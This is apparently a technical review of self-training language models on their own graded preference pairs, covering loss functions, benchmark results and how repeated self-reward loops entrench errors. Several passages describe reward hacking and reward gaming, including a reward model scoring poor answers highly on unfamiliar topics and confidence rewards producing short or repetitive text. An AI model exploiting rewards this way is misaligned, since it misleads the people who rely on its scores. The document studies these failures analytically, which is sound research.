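At the first step, the three methods that use preference strength have identical gradients, a fifth the size of DPO's. They differ only as the gap grows. If preference strength helps in a short training run, the reason may be that doubtful labels get less weight, rather than that each pair has a stopping point.

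Both weighting methods performed well. Geometric averaging won 85 percent of comparisons on the planning data, ahead of DPO and well ahead of the soft-label loss. It used a $\beta$ of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO, and the higher value partly offsets the weaker updates that averaging produces. It also did best in an online test where the labels came from the policy's implicit rewards, a setting close to self-training. DPO did worse there because hard labels exaggerated small and unreliable preferences.

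Afzali and colleagues used very small judges, with 125 million and 500 million parameters, to label data for larger models. After training on human comparisons, the judges agreed with people on only 63 to 69 percent of pairs. The researchers measured how often a reward model preferred the larger model's response after preference training to its response before. Averaged over two pairs of models and three datasets, weighting each pair by the judge's confidence reached 72.3 percent. Keeping only the most confident 30 percent of pairs reached 68.5 percent, so the less confident pairs still helped when given a low weight. Each result comes from a single run.

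These results and the failure of constant smoothing suggest that much of the benefit comes from giving doubtful pairs less influence. The third-epoch result from margin matching suggests that stopping points matter too, particularly in long runs. No experiment here varies the two effects separately with the same model and data.

### Pushing harder on strong preferences

Preference strength can also increase the push from strong pairs. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an amount $\delta$ that grows with the difference in quality:

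$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta - \delta)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 2$, a pair with a gap of 20 nats still gets a push of 0.50, compared with 0.12 under DPO. A pair with no offset behaves exactly as in DPO. The offset sets a margin for the gap to exceed but doesn't cap the gap, so the target gap is still infinite for every pair.

The offset loss can still achieve more reward for the same distance from the starting model. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and measured each run's average reward and distance from the starting model. They picked out the runs that no other run beat on both measures. At each of three dataset sizes, the offset method produced at least two thirds of these runs.

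Offsets require reliable estimates of how much better one response is than another, and people are often inconsistent when they give scores. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal et al., 2025) instead uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. If A beats B more clearly than C beats D, the policy's current difference in implicit reward between C and D becomes the offset for A and B. A self-judge could in principle make such comparisons even if its probabilities were on the wrong scale.

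However, an offset that the policy calculates for itself can grow during training. Chittepu and colleagues found that unbounded offsets made the loss fluctuate rapidly and sometimes explode. They had to cap the offsets and calculate them with a slowly changing copy of the policy.

The researchers also found that a model can get better at ranking responses while getting worse at writing them. The version of their method that gave every preference equal representation was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the nearest baseline at predicting which response was better. It gained this accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones, and they found that this tradeoff can lower the quality of the model's responses. The planning experiment had a similar result, since the model trained with the loss that best predicted preferences wrote worse plans than the model trained with DPO.

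### What preference strength cannot fix

A soft label protects the policy only if the judge is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. A judge that gives 0.99 to nearly every winner sets stopping points of 46 nats or more, so its soft labels are hard ones in practice. When PaLM 2 labelled several popular preference datasets for *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*, most strengths fell between 0.95 and 1. PSO makes the problem worse by keeping the strongest pair for each prompt and then raising its strength.

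Suppose a judge assigns its choices a probability of 0.95 but is right only 75 percent of the time. A label of 0.75 would set the target gap at 11 nats, but the label of 0.95 sets it at 29. When the judge is wrong, the loss moves the policy toward the worse response just as strongly. Soft labels therefore do little about false claims that the model rates as true.

Rescaling the judge's probabilities helps if the judge is overconfident by a similar amount on every comparison. For example, halving the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" turns a strength of 0.95 into 0.81 and halves the stopping gap, as doubling $\beta$ would. Rescaling can't correct a judge that is more confident about its mistakes than about its correct verdicts, and finding the right scale requires evidence from outside the model.

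Houliston and colleagues estimate uncertainty from disagreement among several reward models and shrink the updates from uncertain preference pairs. This improved on DPO in a small test with GPT-2 Medium, but it can't detect mistakes that all the reward models share.

A finite stopping point also doesn't determine how the policy reaches it. A gap of 4 nats can mean that the winner has become more likely and the loser less likely, or that both have become less likely, with the winner down 6 nats and the loser down 10. Researchers call the second outcome likelihood displacement, and the lost probability goes to responses that may not appear in any pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* found that DPO sharply reduced the likelihood of both responses and that the soft-label loss reduced it less, but argues that this decline is not always harmful in open-ended writing.

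*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this lack of coverage. DPO treats its estimated rewards as exact, even for kinds of response that the data barely include. The paper's method trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses that have a reasonable probability under all of them. Preference strength can't correct for poor coverage because it describes only the pairs in the dataset. OSP has some protection because it samples new responses at every step, so a bad response that becomes more likely will eventually appear in a pair. PSO lacks that protection because it builds its dataset before training.

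### Can weak preferences still teach something?

Giving less influence to pairs with a weak preference can discard useful examples, because two responses can be almost tied when both are excellent, and either would then be good to imitate. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that such pairs are useful with a different loss.

About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have scores less than one point apart. Pang and colleagues first grouped the pairs by score difference and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Pairs with smaller differences produced worse models. They then used DPO only on pairs whose scores differed by at least half a point, starting with the largest differences. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, they switched to supervised fine-tuning on the winning response, which raises the winner's probability without lowering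 the loser's.

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.4 percent with ordinary DPO to 14.4 percent with the mixed method. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions, the win rate fell from 20.4 to 16.6 percent. The result also depended heavily on the score gap used as the cutoff for fine-tuning. The AlpacaEval rate was only 6.5 percent when the researchers used fine-tuning for all pairs less than one point apart, and 3.8 percent when the cutoff was 1.5 points. Fine-tuning on near-ties can therefore help, but the evidence is limited to a small share of the data and one kind of benchmark.

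The method may not carry over to self-training. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, including GPT-4, so fine-tuning on its winners lets a smaller model imitate stronger ones. In a self-training loop, both responses come from the policy itself. In Yuan's and Wang's experiments, fine-tuning a model on its own top-rated responses brought no improvement. When two responses are nearly tied, there is even less reason to think that the winner is better than what the model usually writes.

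## How much have models improved by training on their own graded pairs?

Models that train on their own judgments have made large gains on chat benchmarks. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, won 23 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo before this training and 44 percent after. Gains on tests with answer keys have been small, and some scores have fallen. The contrast matters because another language model picks the winner on nearly all of the chat benchmarks.

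### The 2024 experiments

Yuan and colleagues produced three versions of Llama 2 70B. The first was trained only on human examples, and the other two came from successive rounds of training on pairs the model had generated and graded itself. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9 percent to 15.4 and then 20.4 percent. Meta's chat version of the same model scored 13.9 percent, although Meta had used more than a million human annotations to train it.

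The judge improved as well. The first version ranked pairs of responses in the same order as people 78.7 percent of the time, and the third did so 81.7 percent of the time, even though the new training pairs contained no examples of judging. The seed examples of judging, drawn from human data, had made a bigger difference, raising the figure from 65.1 to 78.7 percent.

Over the same rounds, the average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. The length-controlled win rate did not exist yet, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. The third version won 66 percent of comparisons against a model fine-tuned only on human-written answers and lost 18 percent, while the first version lost more often than it won. The test was small, and people can also prefer longer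 answers.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a method that trains a model's judging directly, whereas in Self-Rewarding judging improves only as a side effect. The model scores each response 11 times. It then takes the response whose scores vary most and compares its written judgments of that response on how well they apply the scoring rules. The best and worst judgments become a preference pair. The researchers added these pairs in the first two of four training rounds. They also controlled response length by choosing the shortest of the near-best responses as the winner and the longest of the near-worst as the loser.

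Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on its own graded pairs and given extra training in judging. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 20.6 to 29.1 percent. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so growing length does not explain these gains. Self-Rewarding, which lacks the extra training in judging, reached 35.5 percent on AlpacaEval and 27.3 percent on Arena-Hard with the same length control. The extra training therefore added about 4 points on AlpacaEval, but the 1.8-point difference on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error.

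Before the loop began, fine-tuning on Yuan's human-ranked examples of judging had already raised the Arena-Hard score to 24.2 percent, accounting for more than two fifths of the total gain. The judge was still weak after four rounds, agreeing with GPT-4 on only 57 percent of a set of pairs that the original Llama 3 had written. It agreed with GPT-4 on 64 percent of the pairs that it had itself picked as the best and worst of seven.

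### OSP with little data

Zhai and colleagues compared OSP with RLHF on TinyLlama, using the same human comparisons to train OSP's judge and RLHF's reward model. Separate scoring models graded the results.

| Method | Dialogue, all data | Dialogue, 2% of data | Summaries, all data | Summaries, 2% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.932 | 0.924 | 2.78 | 1.82 |
| OSP | 0.958 | 0.955 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

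When Zhai and colleagues cut the human data to 2 percent, OSP performed almost as well as before, while RLHF's summaries became much worse. For dialogue, however, they also raised β from 0.001 to 0.02 and sampled nine responses per prompt instead of seven, because the judge's preferences had become weaker.

They then tested whether a judge trained on helpful dialogue could guide the policy on unfamiliar topics, using questions about baking and academic life. The OSP paper shows the results only as curves. The PSO paper gives numbers for what appears to be the same experiment, since its dialogue scores and standard deviations match OSP's for all five methods the papers share. On baking, PSO scored higher than the fine-tuned model, while RLHF scored lower, at 0.783. On academic life, PSO scored 0.886, the fine-tuned model 0.795 and RLHF 0.718. Zhai and colleagues attribute RLHF's decline to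 reward hacking, in which the reward model gave high scores to poor answers on topics it had not learned about.

This is good evidence that a language model's preferences can generalize to new topics better than those of a reward model trained on the same comparisons. But the same scoring model graded all the answers, and it was trained on votes from these forums, so it may favor some of the same qualities in answers as the judge.

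In OSP's most striking result, GPT-4 preferred the summaries a model wrote after training on only 200 prompts to those it wrote before, 95 percent of the time. Zhai and colleagues used Mistral 7B Instruct and gave it no examples of judging. The model wrote 21 summaries of each forum post, which gave about 2,000 pairs in total.

The figure measures a win over a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B Instruct, not the original. Before the loop, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on roughly 18,500 human-preferred summaries from 20 percent of the dataset. Training on short forum summaries may have made Mistral's writing worse, and if so, some of the gain only restored what the model could already do. GPT-4 also compared the two models' answers on only 50 prompts, judging each pair in both orders.

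### Newer models and methods

PSO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 22.9 to 43.7 percent in one round. The table compares PSO with other self-judging methods that started from the same model.

| Method | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| SAO | 1 | 33.3% | 28.1% |
| Self-Rewarding with length control | 4 | 35.5% | 27.3% |
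| Meta-Rewarding | 4 | 39.4% | 29.1% |
| PSO | 1 | 43.7% | 29.2% |

The methods differ by up to 10 points on AlpacaEval but by less than 2 on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so no method is clearly ahead on harder questions. The comparison is also uneven, because Zhai and colleagues copied the Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding figures from the earlier paper, whose models trained on 20,000 prompts written by Llama 2, while PSO used 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.

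SAO did better with a stronger starting model. Yin and colleagues raised Gemma-2-9B-it from 51.1 to 69.2 percent on AlpacaEval and from 40.8 to 54.3 percent on Arena-Hard. Results for smaller models were mixed. On AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-2B-it rose from 38.1 to 46.2 percent, while Llama 3.2 3B fell from 21.9 to 20.1 percent.

In the newest study, from November 2026, Zhu and colleagues ran three rounds of Self-Rewarding on safety questions and had GPT-5 grade the answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 89.9 to 92.2 percent and Qwen2.5 7B from 86.6 to 90.1. Qwen3 4B finished at nearly 97 percent. Llama 3.2 3B, which SAO had also made slightly worse, fell from 88.6 to 45.4 percent.

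Even successful runs usually level off. Qwen2.5 7B gained 2.2 points on the safety questions in its first round, 1.0 in its second and 0.3 in its third. Self-Rewarding with length control gained 4.5 points on AlpacaEval in its third round and 0.6 in its fourth. More data did not always help. Gemma trained with SAO reached a raw win rate of 74 percent with 10,000 examples and about 72 percent with 60,000, although its length-controlled win rate rose from 70 to 76 percent.

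These models are small by current standards. The largest is Llama 2 70B, from 2023, and most have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger models are better judges, so they might gain more from their own labels, but they also start with fewer easy mistakes to correct. These experiments cannot show which effect would be greater.

### Where PSO's gain came from

PSO changes both how the judge answers and how the policy learns from the answer. Zhai and colleagues tested these changes separately.

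| How the judge answers | Label | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 22.9% | 1,899 |
| Points out of five | Hard | 28.2% | 2,197 |
| Points out of five | Soft | 30.1% | 2,158 |
| "A" or "B" | Hard | 41.7% | 2,275 |
| "A" or "B" | Soft, as the judge gave it | 35.7% | 2,050 |
| "A" or "B" | Soft, rescaled | 43.7% | 1,993 |

Ordinary self-training with point scores and hard labels accounts for 5.3 points of the total gain of 20.7. Asking the judge to choose between "A" and "B" adds 13.5, about two thirds. Preference strength adds the last 2.0, and only after rescaling.

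The 13.5 points probably come partly from extra training data, as well as from better judgment. Llama 3 8B often fails to produce a usable verdict when it grades with point scores, so the "A" or "B" method yields more data to train on.

The 2-point gain from preference strength could be due to chance. Yin and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for win rates on this benchmark, so the difference between two models could be off by about 2 points. The 6-point loss from using the judge's own strengths is less likely to be due to chance.

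Rescaled strengths had a clearer effect on length, making answers 12 percent shorter than hard labels did. The judge's unscaled strengths also led to shorter answers, but perhaps only because the model had learned less and so stayed closer to its starting point. That can't explain the result with rescaled strengths, which produced the shortest answers of any trained model and also the highest win rate.

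A comparison with Self-Judge suggests that the choice of pairs matters too. Self-Judge reached 36.6 percent, 5 points below PSO's hard-label version, though both train with DPO on single-token verdicts. The methods differ in several details, but one likely cause of the gap is that PSO keeps only the strongest pair. If so, using preference strength to choose pairs helped more than using it in the loss.

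### Why hard labels failed for OSP but not for PSO

Hard labels lowered PSO's score by about 2 points. In OSP's test, hard labels made self-training ineffective. The outside grader's scores improved when the DPO loss first fell slightly, but got worse as the loss fell further, a typical sign of overfitting.

The labels were much less reliable in OSP's test. Zhai and colleagues used the TinyLlama judge that agreed with people only 57 percent of the time, so with hard labels, 43 of every 100 verdicts would train the policy at full weight toward the response people rejected. Llama 3 8B is a better judge. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* found that, across five datasets, the model agreed with people on 60 percent of pairs with a basic prompt and 72 percent with an improved one.

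PSO also discards most of the near-ties that OSP keeps, which leaves the soft-label loss with less to correct.

Online sampling may also matter. If OSP's policy develops a bad habit that the judge scores highly, the habit appears in later training pairs and can grow stronger. PSO's data can't pick up new habits because the starting model generated all of it. Hard labels have worked well in other runs of this kind. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, one round of DPO on self-judged pairs raised two models' AlpacaEval scores by 13.6 and 16.3 points.

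The value of β may explain why OSP's soft labels worked without rescaling. With a label of 0.6, training stops widening the margin between a pair's responses at 4.1 nats when β is 0.1, but at 20 nats when β is 0.02, the value that Zhai and colleagues used with 2 percent of the dialogue data. If PSO's β was near 0.1, its unscaled labels would have stopped training early, and rescaling would have let the policy move further, as OSP's small β already did. No experiment has varied judge accuracy, pair selection, online sampling and β separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

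### What the graders reward

A self-judge and a benchmark's grader are both language models, and they may share the same biases. Yin and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They trained Gemma-2-9B-it on 10,000 of its own prompts, varied the judge that chose the better answer, and used Qwen2 72B to grade the trained models.

| Who chose the winners | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
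|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.5% | 39.3% |
| Gemma itself | 70.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 34.4% |
| Random choice | Not reported | 8.8% |

Gemma's choices were clearly informative, since training on random ones ruined the model. They also led to better scores than the choices of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma is a surprisingly good judge, but its choices may also have favoured traits that the grader rewards. Length seems to be one of them, because Gemma's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 21 points to 7 when the benchmark corrects for it.

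Using more graders only partly helps. Three other language models also preferred the self-trained Gemma, and its raw win rate rose by 27 to 33 points depending on the grader, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 4 to 11 points. A second round of SAO raised the raw rate by 12 points and the length-controlled rate by only 4.

AlpacaEval can also make small models look better than they are. SAO's 9-billion-parameter Gemma had a length-controlled win rate of 69.2 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for GPT-4o, and PSO's Llama 3 8B had 43.7 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for Claude 3 Opus. The grader rated the small models' answers highly, but these results don't show that the small models had become more capable than much larger ones.

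Scores on tests with answer keys have changed little. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 70B, the score on GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent between the first and third versions of the model, and the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 57.5 to 53.1 percent. The gains on chat benchmarks were also smallest in mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that the training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

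SAO left Gemma's average on six such tests almost unchanged, at 74.4 compared with 74.3. Its GSM8K score fell by 2 points, while its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, rose from 46.4 to 49.6 percent, a difference of 16 questions. Preference training on UltraFeedback prompts with outside labels did worse, lowering Gemma's average to 70.4.

The chat gains are probably at least partly real. They remain after correcting for length, appear with several graders and agree with Yuan and colleagues' small human test. For many users, a clearer and more complete answer is a real improvement even if training added no knowledge to the model. But Yuan and colleagues are the only group here that asked people to compare the finished models, so the size of the improvement for users remains uncertain.

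### How self-sufficient were these models?

All of these experiments used some outside help, but the amount varied widely.

| Experiment | Training before the loop | Prompts | Outside help with judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 3,200 human-written examples | From another chat model | 1,630 examples filtered by human rankings |
| Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | Meta's instruction tuning | From another chat model | The same human-ranked examples |
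| OSP, TinyLlama | Human-preferred responses | Human conversations and forum posts | 2 to 100 percent of the human comparisons |
| OSP, Mistral 7B | Its developers' instruction tuning and about 18,500 summaries | Forum posts | None |
| PSO, Llama 3 8B | Meta's instruction tuning | UltraFeedback | One example in the prompt, and a scaling factor |
| SAO, Gemma and Llama 3 | Their developers' instruction tuning | Self-written, from outside personas | None |

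Yang and colleagues treat self-trained judges as a borderline case between human-based evaluation and evaluation without people, depending on what evidence still anchors the judge. By that standard, OSP's main results with TinyLlama depend most on human judgments, and SAO relies least on outside evidence. With Llama 3 8B, SAO gained less than a version trained with an outside reward model's labels, reaching a length-controlled win rate of 33.3 percent compared with 53.7 percent. With Gemma, the gap was only about 3 points.

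*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* gives the clearest measure of how much outside help adds. The researchers fine-tuned two models to imitate answers by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, and then trained each with one round of DPO. They compared three judges: the model alone, the model with DeepSeek-V3's answer as a reference, and an outside reward model.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
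|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0% | 27.1% | 14.4% | 23.4% |
| Imitation only | 53.9% | 42.2% | 48.8% | 56.5% |
| Imitation, then self-judging | 67.5% | 53.8% | 65.1% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, then self-judging with references | 73.1% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Imitation, then outside reward model | 73.9% | 58.6% | 66.8% | 72.2% |

Training both models to imitate 60,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3, which cost only about $40, raised their AlpacaEval scores by about twice as much as the self-judging that followed. Self-judging still raised the scores a lot, and with references it roughly matched the outside reward model.

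The researchers repeated the Llama 3 experiment with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3. Self-judging without references then raised the AlpacaEval score by 14 points but the Arena-Hard score only from 40.7 to 41.7 percent. With references, the Arena-Hard score reached 58.3 percent. In the main experiment, references also substantially improved results in coding and mathematics, where a judge that cannot solve a problem can still compare each attempt with a better answer.

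## What happens to errors when the loop repeats?

Most self-judging experiments run for one to four rounds, which is long enough to show a gain but may be too short to show what happens to the judge's mistakes. A wrong label in the first round changes the model that writes the second round's responses and, in some methods, the model that judges them.

### One wrong judgment

Suppose a model has learned the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. When a user asks about it, 40 percent of the model's responses repeat the myth. When the same model judges a response that repeats the myth against one that denies it, it assigns a 70 percent probability that the one repeating the myth is better.

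In the first round, about half of all random pairs contain one response that repeats the myth and one that doesn't, and the judge prefers the myth with a strength of 0.7. With a soft-label loss, β = 1 and training that runs to the stopping point, the odds of the myth grow by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and its share of responses rises from 40 to 61 percent.

What happens in later rounds depends on what the loop updates. OSP keeps the starting model as both judge and reference, so the second round has the same target as the first and the myth stays at 61 percent. If the loop updates the reference model every round, the same verdict multiplies the myth's odds again. If it also updates the judge, as Self-Rewarding does, the verdict can change too. The table's values for the judge's strength in later rounds are invented.

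| What the loop updates | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither judge nor reference | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Reference only | 61% | 78% | 89% |
| Both, and the judge grows surer of the myth (0.8, then 0.9) | 61% | 86% | 98% |
| Both, and the judge learns better (0.5, then 0.3) | 61% | 61% | 40% |

The safety of the fixed endpoint in the first row depends on β. With β = 0.1, the same verdict multiplies the odds by about 4,800, and the myth appears in more than 99.9 percent of responses after one full round. Self-Rewarding uses hard labels, which have no endpoint.

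A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout training, so researchers can measure its biases once and know that they will persist. But the policy's responses change during training, and a judge that was accurate on the starting model's responses may be less accurate on those produced a thousand steps later. Any consistent bias, such as the preference for long answers in OSP's judge, also pushes the policy in the same direction at every step, and because the judge is never updated, training can't correct its errors.

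A judge that is updated each round can get better at grading, as "Self-Rewarding Language Models" hoped, but it can also become more lenient. A rise in the average score that a model gives itself may therefore reflect better responses or looser grading, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

### An updated judge in practice

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of loop on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, ranked them by implicit reward, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. In a second version, an outside reward model ranked the responses. The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers.

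| Model and source of labels | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, its own | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2, outside | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3, its own | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3, outside | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

Repeated training did not harm Llama 2 when the labels were good. The comparison favors the outside labels, because the researchers also used the datasets' answer keys to make them more accurate, but it still shows that the problem comes from the model's own judgments.

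Those verdicts were unstable even for Llama 3. After the first round, the new model and its predecessor ranked only 39 percent of response pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They picked the same best and worst response for 3 percent of prompts, compared with 5 percent by chance. The researchers attribute this to bias accumulating in the rewards. The changing rankings could also mean that each round partly undoes the last, which would waste training but not push the model steadily in any direction.

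The researchers used an implicit reward as this judge because models of this size judge poorly from a prompt. When they tried prompted scores, performance fell from the first round.

### Why repetition sharpens the first answer

The loop is easier to study in mathematics, because researchers can check every answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which the reward comes from the model's own confidence or agreement with itself. Its main example is majority voting, in which the model solves a problem several times and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Solutions that reach that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.

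As in DPO's derivation, the best policy under a KL penalty reweights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. With majority voting, solutions that reach the favoured answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and the rest gain a factor of 1. If $p$ is the favoured answer's share before an update and $p'$ its share afterwards, then

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

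Each full update multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, provided that the updated policy becomes the reference for the next round. With β = 1 that factor is about 2.7. Suppose the model's most common answer is wrong and the correct answer comes a close second:

| Answer | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common, wrong | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
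| Second, correct | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| All others | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

The most common answer would also have climbed to 93 percent if it had been correct, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. Researchers call this sharpening. An initial five-point lead becomes near-certainty after three updates, and with β = 0.1 a single full update would take the leading answer from 40 percent to above 99.99 percent.

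Real training takes only one small step per round, but He and colleagues argue that it moves toward the same result. According to their theorem, the policy converges on the initial majority answer if the majority never changes and every step raises its share. The second condition is too weak as stated, because a share that rose at every step could still level off at 70 percent. The first depends on taking many samples. With eight samples and a split as close as 40 to 35, the correct answer will sometimes win the vote, so luck in the early rounds can determine which answer the model becomes certain of.

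A prompted judge doesn't have to favour the most common answer. If the model can recognize the correct solution, the same arithmetic makes the 35 percent answer the most common one. Self-judging therefore avoids pure sharpening to the extent that the judgments add information beyond how often the policy produces each answer. A judge that favours familiar text would add little to a majority vote.

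### The rise and the collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with majority voting worked as well as training on the true answers, and at times better. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and accuracy on the test problems both fell.

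The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem, for five different rewards. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The five rewards all pay for confidence, but they fail differently because each has its own cheap way to score well.

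| Reward | What raises it | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Likely tokens, and fewer of them | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability per token | Likely tokens at any length | Repetitive text |
| Low average entropy | Little doubt about each next token | Repetitive text |

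In a second experiment, the researchers picked 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained a fresh copy of the model on each one for 100 passes, using the average log-probability as the reward. On 22 problems, training only reinforced the model's initial answer, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the highest-reward sample was usually correct.

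Reinforcing a model's wrong answers doesn't always hurt its performance on other problems. In another test, the researchers trained on 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model came to give its wrong answers consistently, yet its scores on two competition sets went up. They attribute this to sharpening, which also affects problems outside the training set and helps on those where the model's most common answer is right. Training on up to 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more, reward and accuracy again diverged. They suspect that a model can memorize a few answers without changing much else.

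The starting model largely determines how long training lasts before it fails. Under majority voting, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5 1.5B within 200. A version of the Qwen model trained on a stronger model's reasoning still gave mostly correct rewards at the end of training.

Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) reach a similar conclusion with different rewards in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* All of their runs eventually collapsed, so they stopped each one at its best validation score. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per problem.

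| Model | Before | Best reward without answers | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42.7% | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 43.9% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.9% | Collapsed at once | 26.4% |

The Qwen gains are large, but the best reward in every successful case was a length penalty, which measures neither the model's confidence nor its correctness. Responses were limited to about 4,000 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the penalty mainly taught the models to finish within that limit. Choosing the best checkpoint also requires a validation set with known answers, so the method still needs some supervision. Zhang and colleagues left out the KL penalty, which may have hastened the collapses.

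Neither study tests the kind of loop that OSP or Self-Rewarding uses. Both cover mathematics with checkable answers, and He and colleagues say that general self-rewarding methods are outside their scope. In their closest test to a prompted judge, the model checked its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its true accuracy kept improving. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so this is about the most favourable case for a self-judge, but it does show that a model supplying its own reward doesn't inevitably collapse.

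### A guarantee of self-agreement

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* appears to point the other way. The paper proves that repeated self-rewarding converges, and describes the process as one that corrects itself and overcomes a poor start. Its reward is the model's own log-probability:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

No judge reads the response. The response that the model was already most likely to write gets the highest reward. With the loss in the paper, a full update gives

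$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

so with β = 1 each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Three answers at 40, 35 and 25 percent move to 46, 36 and 18 percent, then to 58, 34 and 9, then to 73, 25 and 2. (The paper's objective and its loss define β in opposite ways, and these figures follow the loss.) This is sharpening again, slower at first than majority voting but gathering speed.

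The main theorem limits how often the final model is unsure of itself:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

- $y_T^*$ is the response that the final model finds most likely. With $\delta = 0.1$, the left side is the share of prompts on which the model gives that response a probability of 90 percent or less.
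- $n$ is the number of pairs in each round, and $T$ is the number of rounds.
- $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top response, so a model that gives its top response a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a $\kappa_0$ of 1,000.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its own top response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, that a top response has over the runner-up.

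The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy for each round, and that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero throughout.

The guarantee doesn't require the model's answers to be correct. A model that starts with 40 percent probability on a wrong answer and ends with 99 percent on the same answer satisfies it. The paper acknowledges this when it describes the early rounds as aligning the model internally and not with an external preference, but it also calls the result a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem doesn't support that claim, because the starting model's biases can remain intact even as its uncertainty fades over the rounds.

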